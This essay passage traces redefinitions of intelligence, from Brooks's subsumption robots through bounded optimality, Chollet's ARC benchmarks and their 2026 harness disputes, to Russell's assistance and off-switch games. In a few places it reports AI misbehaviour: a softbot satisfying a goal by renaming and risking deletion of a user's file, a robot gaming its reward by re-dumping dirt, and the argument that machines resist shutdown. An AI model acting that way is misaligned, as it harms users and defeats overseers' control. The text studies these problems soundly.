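Each layer is a network of finite state machines, simple devices that switch between a few states when a message arrives or a timer runs out. A higher layer takes control by tapping into a wire in a lower one. It can *inhibit* an output, which blocks the messages on that wire, or *suppress* an input, which blocks them and substitutes its own, which the receiving machine processes just like the originals. In the later version of the system, each message keeps control for only two ticks of the clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so the lower layer takes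 over again if the higher one stops sending.

Suppose Allen is crossing an otherwise empty room when a person appears ahead of it, 45 degrees to the left. Brooks gives no figures, so this example assumes that the exploring layer pulls the robot straight ahead with a strength of 2 and that an obstacle one metre away pushes it back with a strength of 1. If the person stays at the same angle as the robot approaches, the sums are as follows.

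| Distance to the person | Strength of the push | Direction in which the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.25 | 6 degrees to the right |
| 1 m | 1 | 29 degrees to the right |
| 0.5 m | 4 | 106 degrees to the right, so sideways and slightly back |

In practice the robot would begin to turn early and probably never get within half a metre of the person. If the person stepped directly in front of it, the halt reflex would stop it whatever the upper layers were sending. No part of the robot identifies a person or plans a detour. The exploring layer compares the distance and direction the robot has travelled with the heading it chose, and sends a correction when they don't match. It receives no information about the obstacle.

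### What the robots did and did not do

Herbert, the most ambitious of the early robots, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules sent each other no messages, and it kept no information for longer than three seconds. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and moved the arm when the wheels stopped, which they did once the can-finding module had lined the robot up with a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can, and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

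Brooks reports tens of trials in which Herbert reliably found cans, more than 100 successful pick-ups and many hours of navigation. Herbert performed the whole task, from searching to bringing the can back, only once, in a final run, partly because its chips worked loose from their sockets every 15 minutes or less. These results are good evidence that the separate skills worked but weak evidence that the complete robot did, and Brooks thought researchers should be testing complete robots.

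Herbert found its way home with rules such as turning left after going south through a door, and it switched to a different set of rules when its fingers were holding a can. Observers thought it was building maps and planning routes, and Brooks takes their mistake as a warning against assuming that complicated behaviour needs complicated machinery inside. One could also turn his charge about the chair against him, because Herbert's designers had worked out which rules would lead it back and which features would pick out a can.

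Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground without a central model of its body or even of a single leg. Another version learned to coordinate its legs, using a switch on its belly that sent a negative signal when it sagged. It settled into a stable gait after about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two. But no robot in the laboratory had learned an entirely new behaviour, and an attempt to produce such a behaviour by simulated evolution had failed.

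In 1990 Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem, and in 1991 he wrote that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale to very complex systems. He also needed a way to choose between behaviours so that a robot would meet its designer's long-term goals, such as cleaning the floor. This was the nearest he came to the alignment problem, but he treated it as one more part of making robots work, and his case for redefining intelligence was about capability throughout.

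### Kirsh's case for concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). He takes Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. A concept, for Kirsh, is more than an internal signal. Someone who has the concept of red can recognize what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might be red too. Brooks's robots had many internal signals that varied with things in the world, and these count as representations on a loose definition, but the dispute was about representations that a system can combine and reason with.

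Kirsh agrees that perception can control more than most researchers had assumed. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a matching corner and try the piece, without predicting what will happen ten moves later, because one correct piece never spoils another. He thinks this works only when the world offers enough cues and a locally sensible move has no disastrous consequences. He lists five kinds of activity that often fail these conditions:

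- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
- using advice or a recipe, which somebody else has written from another point of view
- solving problems, such as rearranging a refrigerator to fit in a new pot
- creative activities, including much of language.

Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need little thought, but someone first has to work out how many guests there are and whether the loaded tray can be carried safely to the parlour.

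Kirsh argues that concepts also matter within perception, learning and control. A robot that retraces its steps sees everything from the other side, so a stored snapshot won't match unless it records the scene independently of viewpoint. A robot that picks up Coke cans by detecting a red streak and a shiny circle can't transfer the skill to a coffee cup, because the cup has neither. For control, he says Brooks's robots follow a "refrigerator model of desire", in which the robot opens the door and takes whatever satisfies its strongest urge. This model doesn't allow for skipping a bad breakfast to have a five-course lunch. Kirsh grants that an engineer could build all the right responses into the circuits in advance, but argues that the engineer would have used concepts to work them out.

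Several of these arguments rest on Kirsh finding it "hard to see how" a system could manage without concepts. Papert had attacked Dreyfus for the same kind of reasoning. But in the coffee cup example, Kirsh makes a definite prediction that skills built on task-specific features will not generalize, and nothing Brooks reported from his robots contradicted it.

### What Brooks allowed

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks says it is a mistake to read him as rejecting all representation. He rejected traditional AI representations and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but he allowed a layer to have a partial model of whatever was relevant to its task. His evidence was Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed to map an office as it wandered. Each time Toto detected a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a free group of finite state machines came to represent that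 place and linked to the groups for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that place through the links and indicated which way Toto should go next from its current position.

Brooks concludes that such robots can have predictions, plans and goals, as long as these are not central, symbolic or available for a separate reasoning program to manipulate. This makes his view easier to defend and answers part of Kirsh's objection about things beyond the reach of the senses. It also makes the claim that representation is the wrong unit much harder to test, because when a critic points to a useful map, a defender can reply that it is not the traditional kind. Brooks made no similar concession about reasoning. Some colleagues suspected that he privately expected robots to need a symbolic planner on top of the reactive layers, but he denied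 it and wrote that his approach "can be extended to cover the whole story".

### Etzioni's robots without bodies

Brooks wanted AI systems to be *situated*, meaning that they deal with a real, changing environment, and *embodied*, meaning that they have a physical body. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that studying complete agents in real environments was valuable but didn't think the agents needed bodies. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) argues that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. Operating systems and databases are also real environments that AI researchers didn't invent for their experiments. Experiments there are inexpensive, and researchers can study planning without first spending years on noisy sensors.

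Etzioni's group built a software robot, or *softbot*, for the UNIX operating system. It sensed its environment through commands such as the one that lists files, and acted through commands that move or compress them. The group called it Rodney, presumably after Brooks, and gave it nearly everything that Brooks had removed from his robots. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a planner, explicit goals and a central store of beliefs. A user could tell the softbot to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that hadn't changed for a week, and it would work out which commands to use.

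Files come and go, so Rodney's information was always incomplete and often out of date, as Brooks had predicted for central models. To cope, the softbot marked facts as true, false or unknown and gathered information while planning. This raised a new problem. If a user asked for the file named "core-dump", the planner could satisfy the request by renaming somebody's paper "core-dump", which would be disastrous if the next step was to delete the file. Etzioni and colleagues therefore separated goals of finding something out from goals of making it true, and let users specify conditions that the plan must not change. They were trying to make a useful assistant, but they had already met a small example of a machine satisfying an explicit goal without doing what the user wanted.

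Etzioni's group soon extended the softbot to the internet, where it could use mail, file transfer and early search tools (Etzioni and Weld, 1994, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*). Today's coding agents work in much the same setting, issuing commands, reading the output and revising their plans. They have become very capable without bodies, which is strong evidence for Etzioni's claim that AI research didn't need to start with robots.

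### What became of the idea

Brooks had more influence on robotics. In 1990 he co-founded iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, which went on sale in 2002, cleaned floors by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture, without a map of the home. That is good commercial evidence for his claim about simple levels of intelligence. But in 2015 iRobot released a Roomba that used a camera to build a map, so that it could clean in orderly rows and resume where it had stopped to recharge. Kirsh had said that a robot couldn't tell some things by looking around, and whether it has already cleaned the next room is one of them.

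Many robot builders kept fast reactive layers for tasks such as avoiding collisions and put a planner above them, although Brooks had dismissed that combination as a way of postponing the planner's problems. Self-driving cars depart further from his design, because they constantly update a detailed model of the road and predict what drivers and pedestrians will do next.

Neural networks are the hardest case for Brooks, who had written that his approach was completely unrelated to them. A current model can take a photograph of the person, the chair and the banana and suggest standing on the chair. It does the abstraction that Brooks accused researchers of doing for their programs, so he was right that a machine should have to do this itself. But it relies on large internal representations that it learned from data and uses for many tasks, whereas he had wanted small detectors, each tuned to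 one activity. He could fairly say that nobody wrote these representations as symbols, and he still emphasized the human design behind such systems when he argued with Richard Sutton in 2019. Even so, learned representations turned out to be a very good unit for building the bulk of a system, which contradicts his stronger claim unless that claim covers only traditional representations.

Some recent robots use a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, with no separate planner. This is close to the direct connection between sensing and acting that Brooks wanted. But many of these networks first learn from a huge number of pictures and sentences, so a coffee cup is not completely new to a robot that has only practised on cans.

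## Bounded optimality and skill acquisition as new definitions

Dreyfus and Brooks objected to their colleagues' ideas about what goes on inside an intelligent system. Stuart Russell in the 1990s and François Chollet in 2019 accepted that intelligence has to do with succeeding at tasks, but thought the usual definition ignored the resources a system needs to succeed. Russell wanted to take into account the computing that goes into a decision, and Chollet the knowledge a system starts with and the practice it gets.

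### A standard that real machines can meet

Russell criticized the ideal of perfect rationality, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. No real machine can do this, because calculating expected utilities takes time and circumstances change in the meantime. An essay on Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is no use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that perfect rationality "imposes fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements" and that the resulting gap between theory and practice was hindering progress in AI. Theorists could prove things about ideal agents, but those proofs did little to help engineers choose between two imperfect programs. Russell and Subramanian's call for a new definition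 was therefore motivated by capability.

Russell had already proposed a replacement with Eric Wefald in 1991. According to Furcy (1999), who summarizes the first chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, they wanted to redefine the whole of AI as the design of agents that act optimally given their limited computing. They weren't alone in this. Horvitz, in *Bounded optimality*, lists his own 1990 dissertation on acting with bounded resources. Russell then set out the argument most fully in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997), which compares four properties that the word "intelligent" might stand for:

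- **Perfect rationality:** the agent does the best thing at every moment.
- **Calculative rationality:** the agent eventually works out what would have been the best thing to do when it started thinking.
- **Metalevel rationality:** the agent also chooses its computations optimally, weighing the benefit of further thought against the delay.
- **Bounded optimality:** the agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

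A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but it would find its move long after its clock had run out. Russell thought that most theoretical work in AI aimed for this property, and that engineers then added shortcuts to make the systems usable. Metalevel rationality addresses the delay by having the agent choose which computation to do next, but that choice is also a computation, often harder than the original problem. If the agent has to choose perfectly and without taking any time, it still needs perfect rationality at the metalevel.

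Bounded optimality avoids this by judging the program as a whole, including whatever time it spends deciding what to think about. In symbols, the best program is

$$\ell^{*} = \underset{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\arg\max} \; V(\text{Agent}(\ell, M), E, U)$$

Here M is the machine, and 𝓛_M is the set of programs ℓ that can run on it. Agent(ℓ, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs ℓ, including any delays. V is the expected utility of that behaviour in the environments E, under the utility function U. "Arg max" gives the program with the highest V. A machine with finite memory always has at least one such program, so a real machine can meet this standard.

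Suppose a delivery robot receives ten addresses and has one second to choose the order in which to visit them. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and the robot can check a million of them per second. The best order is worth 100 points, and a late answer is worth nothing. An exact planner checks every order. A rough planner always goes to the nearest unvisited address, so it looks at only 55 distances. A third program starts with the rough planner's answer and tries to improve it by swapping stops until just before the deadline. The scores for the two inexact programs are invented.

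| Program | Time needed | Expected value | Expected value on a machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 3.6 seconds | 0 | 100 |
| Rough planner | Far less than a second | 85 | 85 |
| Rough planner with improvements | Just under a second | 93 | 95 |

The exact planner is calculatively rational on both machines, even though it earns nothing on the slow one. Of the three programs, the third is best for the slow machine and the exact planner is best for the fast one. Calling any of them bounded-optimal would require showing that no other program the robot could run does better, which is far harder.

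Russell and Subramanian showed this for some simple machines that run a series of decision procedures against a deadline. Their example is an automated mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter in time to send it to the right bin. They also define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

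The weaker property lets engineers build programs for deadlines they don't know in advance. The sorter can run a procedure designed for 1 unit of time, then others designed for 2, 4 and 8 units, and use the latest finished answer when time runs out. If that happens just before 15 units have passed, the 8-unit procedure hasn't finished and the sorter must use the 4-unit answer. A program designed for that deadline could have used a procedure of nearly 15 units. This is close to the worst case, and running the sorter on a machine four times as fast is always enough to match a program designed for the deadline.

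Whether a program is bounded-optimal depends on the machine it runs on, which is a problem for a definition of intelligence. The best possible program for a thermostat's chip is bounded-optimal, but few people would call the thermostat intelligent. So bounded optimality seems to me a better definition of good design than of intelligence. It also takes the utility function as given, which Russell later came to see as the main danger.

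Cognitive scientists have found the idea useful. The Edge essay suggests that when people deviate from classical rationality, we may be comparing them to the wrong standard. A 2015 article in *Science* by Horvitz, Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum applies a similar idea to brains, minds and machines. AI companies rarely try to prove that a program is the best for its hardware, though benchmark results now often include the cost of computing.

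### Chollet's charge for knowledge and practice

A bounded-optimal program can owe all its skill to its designer. If somebody fills a chess program with well-chosen openings, those openings count fully toward its score under the formula. Legg and Hutter's measure also scores the finished agent regardless of how it acquired its skill. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that this hid what was most worth measuring, which was how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

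Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Its results show that it was very skilled at the game, but not how well it could learn something new.

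He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and takes three things into account. *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the situations in the test differ from those in training. Simplified to one task and one course of training, his formula gives a system that has reached the required skill a score of

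$$\text{value of the skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

All the quantities in the fraction are amounts of information, relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalization difficulty is the share of that program that can't be derived from the shortest program that fits the training examples. If the test only repeats the training examples, this share is zero and the skill adds nothing to the measure.

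Suppose two systems learn the same board game to the same level. The generalization difficulty is 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 units of experience, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs 4.9 units, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9), or 0.1. Experience can exceed 1 because information that a system fails to absorb is counted again the next time. The two systems would draw most of their games against each other, but the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure.

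Chollet said openly that he wanted to divert some researchers "away from surpassing humans at tests of skill". He hoped they would instead develop human-like broad abilities, partly through program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that explains the examples it has seen. His motive was also capability. He wanted general AI and thought researchers were measuring progress towards something else. His definition doesn't cover whether such a system would pursue good goals.

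As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, says he has never heard of anyone measuring generalization. Chollet's practical answer to this problem was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

### A puzzle of the ARC kind

Each ARC puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, each input has several separate grey shapes on a black background. Each output has the same shapes in the same places, but one shape is now red and the others are blue.

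1. In the first pair, the shapes cover 2, 3 and 6 squares. The shape with 6 squares is on the left, and it becomes red. The rule could be "colour the largest shape red" or "colour the leftmost shape red".
2. In the second pair, the shapes cover 4 and 5 squares. The shape with 5 squares is on the right, and it becomes red, so the rule isn't about the left.
3. In the third pair, a wide block of 8 squares becomes red and a taller column of 5 squares becomes blue, so the rule isn't about height either.

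The test grid has five shapes, and the largest covers 9 squares. Someone who has settled on the rule of colouring the largest shape can apply it correctly, though no example contained five shapes or a shape of that size. The solver needs to know that touching squares form an object, and how to count and compare. Chollet calls this Core Knowledge and assumes that people have it innately. The three example pairs are the experience, and the differences between them and the test grid create the generalization difficulty.

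Every test-taker gets the same demonstrations, which controls for experience during the test. Priors are much harder to control. A developer could write a function that finds the largest object, or train a system on a million similar puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents the developer from supplying the answers, but not from training the system on many puzzles of the same type. Chollet also acknowledged that ARC doesn't quantify the generalization difficulty of its puzzles, so a percentage score on ARC is not a value of his formula.

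### How the benchmarks fared

For several years, methods that were succeeding elsewhere did poorly on ARC. The winner of the first public competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, a preview version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used roughly 172 times as much computing power.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, then released harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grids but combines several rules or requires a solver to work out what a symbol means. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve every task. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

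| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
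| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The 0.50% score is revised. At the launch in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best result of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Opus 4.6.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition because it scores the number of actions a player takes to learn and win. The Decoder explains that, under the launch rules, the baseline for each game was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. This was divided by the machine's number of actions, and the result was squared and capped at 1. If the person needed 10 actions, a machine that took 12 would get 69% for that level, one that took 20 would get 25%, and one that took 100 would get 1%. Actions count against the machine but the computing between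 them doesn't, so the score accounts for the amount of experience used, as Chollet's definition does, but leaves out the amount of computation, which Russell's includes.

Early models did badly partly because they misinterpreted the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by those two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. In one common failure, a model correctly identified the effect of a single action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked.

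Later arguments concerned the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly after solving open problems in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarized older material instead of cutting it off, and reported a score of 38.3%. That is nearly five times the first score, while OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

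Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark, or one that contains knowledge of its format, is not allowed, while general settings available to every customer are fair. He had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the people who built the harness had supplied the skill. Letting a model remember its own reasoning seems different to me, since a person playing the game can do that too, and it doesn't tell the model anything about the game.

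The foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at four settings for how long the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
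|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More reasoning made the whole test cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls. Bounded optimality is about this kind of trade-off. Under Russell's formula, the harness would also be part of the program, so the two set-ups would rank as different agents even though they run the same model.

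The choice of harness also makes some comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness, so GPT-6.2's 100% doesn't necessarily mean that the score on the Standard harness has risen from 62.7%.

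### Skill acquisition or practice for the test

There is good evidence that some models had encountered the earlier benchmarks in training. OpenAI had trained the preview version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's mapping of digits to colours in its reasoning, although the foundation had presented the puzzles as grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. ARC puzzles were therefore very likely common in the model's training data. This doesn't mean that it had seen the hidden test puzzles, but the puzzle type wasn't new to it, and Chollet's definition gives less credit for skill that depends on such knowledge.

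The November results of ARC Prize also suggest that success on the grids doesn't carry over to the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. If either had acquired a general ability to learn new tasks efficiently, it would probably do better on simple games that need only Core Knowledge. The scoring rule exaggerates the gap, though, since a model that wins with ten times as many moves as a person gets almost no credit. The games are also much longer than the grid puzzles, so a poor memory lowers scores more.

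The evidence of real learning is better for the strongest models on ARC-AGI-3. Astra played games that the ARC Prize foundation had kept private, and the foundation found that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. This resembles the program synthesis that Chollet had recommended, although it came from a large neural network rather than a system designed for the purpose. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, describes a step change in how efficiently Astra learns to solve new environments, in a statement quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

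By mid-November 2026, less than eight months after the benchmark's release, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%. The speed of this rise doesn't settle the matter, because one would expect it either if the companies had trained their models on many invented games of the same sort or if models had become much better at working through long tasks in general, which they had.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When OpenAI presented Astra's result as evidence of AGI, the foundation said it was not making that claim, and Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was pleased that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had advocated for years. But he called the robustness of this ability the key unknown and expected many failures on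 open-ended real-world tasks.

Reports on GPT-6.2 partly fit his expectation. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which relies on another outlet, users complained that the model interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops. The model also scored 53 on an index of coding tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra. User complaints are weak evidence, and a coding index measures skill that a model may already have from training, not how fast it learns. Still, the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't bring improvement everywhere.

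A better test would check what a model can do with a rule after solving a puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) does this for ARC-AGI-1, where top scores are close to the maximum, by testing whether models can reuse a rule in closely related tasks. In the invented puzzle above, someone who understands the rule could presumably also draw a new example of it or spot a pair of grids that breaks it, while a model that can only produce the output grid has learned something narrower.

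Even good results on such a test would not account for priors. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show at most that, within a single unfamiliar game, the best models now learn from about as few actions as people do. They don't show that these models are efficient in Chollet's full sense, because his formula also lowers a model's score for relevant knowledge it gained in training, which nobody has measured. People also have priors beyond Core Knowledge, and many of those who set the human baseline had presumably played video games before.

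Some researchers have tried to solve the puzzles with almost no training data. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which won an award from ARC Prize in 2025, trained a tiny network of about 76,000 parameters from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Measured by skill alone, that is far behind GPT-6.2's 98.5%. The comparison is much less clear by Chollet's definition, but the leaderboard ranks systems by score and shows only their computing costs alongside.

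## Russell's call for machines that pursue human objectives

In his earlier work on bounded optimality, Russell judged a program by how well it served a given utility function. He later argues, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and again in *If We Succeed*, that people can't write a utility function that is safe to give to a very capable machine, so AI researchers should change what they are trying to build. His motive is alignment, although he also expects the old approach to become less workable in ordinary products. He and his colleagues at Berkeley formulated the proposal mathematically, which makes clear what it is expected to achieve and under what conditions.

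### Objectives that people have to supply

Russell accepts the standard definition of intelligence for people, who have their own objectives. He thinks AI researchers were wrong to apply it to machines, which have no objectives until somebody supplies them. If the supplied objective differs from what that person wants, a machine that is more intelligent in the standard sense will be better at bringing about the wrong outcome.

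The first of the argument's two premises is that people will get the objective wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up some dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Rewarding a clean floor instead might lead the robot to lock the family out of the room. Russell compares the situation to stories about a genie, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. He accepts that people can state the objective of Go completely, but thinks they are very unlikely to manage this outside such artificial settings.

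The other premise is that mistakes get worse as machines become more capable. Russell follows Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He adds that a highly competent machine with an imperfectly stated objective would be enough for people to lose control, even if the machine never became conscious or invented goals of its own.

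Russell has offered social media as an early case. A recommendation algorithm can maximize clicks by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. The mechanism is plausible, but he claims only that it may be contributing to polarization.

### The new definition

*Human Compatible* keeps the form of the old definition and changes two words. Machines are *beneficial* (instead of intelligent) to the extent that one can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives (instead of their own). Russell spells this out in three principles:

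1. A machine should have no aim except to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It should start out unsure what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about this should come, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person would rank whole possible futures, including risky ones, if they could examine them properly. He counts almost anything people do or refrain from doing as behaviour, including giving orders, asking for things and building institutions.

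Russell wants machines to predict what each person would prefer, with a separate model for every person on Earth if necessary, and to treat those predictions as uncertain. Readers often take this as a plan to install the right values in machines. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels, who had made a similar assumption, prints Russell's reply that putting in values is exactly the mistake he wants to avoid. Philosophers object to using preferences as the target at all, but the proposal at least doesn't require programmers to agree on what is good.

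Russell describes the change as one from a *unary* to a *binary* notion. A unary property, such as weight, belongs to one thing, while a binary property, such as friendship, holds between two. Under the standard model, researchers can give a machine an objective and measure its performance without considering anyone else. The new model requires them to say whose objectives count and find out whether the machine serves those objectives. Russell treats the standard model as an extreme special case, which applies when people can state everything relevant that the machine might affect.

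It is debatable whether this is a new definition of intelligence. The new machine still chooses the actions with the highest expected value, so Russell keeps the old account of good decision-making. He changes whose objective the machine serves and how much information it has about that objective. He calls this a "change in the definition of AI itself", which is more accurate because he is redefining what the field should build.

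### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the proposal a mathematical form, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Russell now calls an assistance game. In ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using this for alignment. If a robot watches a person make coffee every morning and copies the person's reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach.

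They solve both problems by making the person and the robot players in one game. Formally, the game is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible preferences. One of them, θ, is the human's actual preference, and only the human observes it.
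- R is the reward function, whose value depends on the state, both actions and θ.
- P₀ gives the probabilities of the initial state and of θ, which both players know.
- γ is the discount factor.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The person and the robot get the same reward, so neither gains at the other's expense. The robot has to infer what that reward is from the person's actions, whereas in Legg and Hutter's set-up the environment sends the agent a reward at every step.

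Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The robot starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

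A human who ignores the robot will make two staples, because staples are worth slightly more. The robot then infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The human could instead show the robot that the two items are worth about the same by making one of each.

| The human makes | The robot makes | Value of the human's items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
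| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain 4.1 in the second. The shared reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, without either being told to. The paper therefore suggests that designers should expect users to demonstrate things differently when a machine is learning from them.

When two cooperating players each have private information, the time needed to compute the best pair of policies can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because the human's only private information is θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains the simplification with a person and a robot who earn a reward of 1 if they prepare the recipe that the person wants. The two-player game can be turned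 into a problem for a single coordinator, who doesn't know the recipe but chooses the robot's action and sets a rule for what the person should do under each possible recipe. This problem is exponentially easier to solve, but large versions of it are still very hard.

The best pair of policies depends on the two players agreeing on a strategy before the human learns θ, which real users don't do. The basic game also keeps θ fixed, so it can't describe changes in people's preferences. Russell knows that these preferences do change, and he worries that a machine might nudge people towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

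### The off-switch game

Russell's main evidence that uncertainty makes machines safer comes from a very small assistance game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

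Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6, and −10 otherwise.
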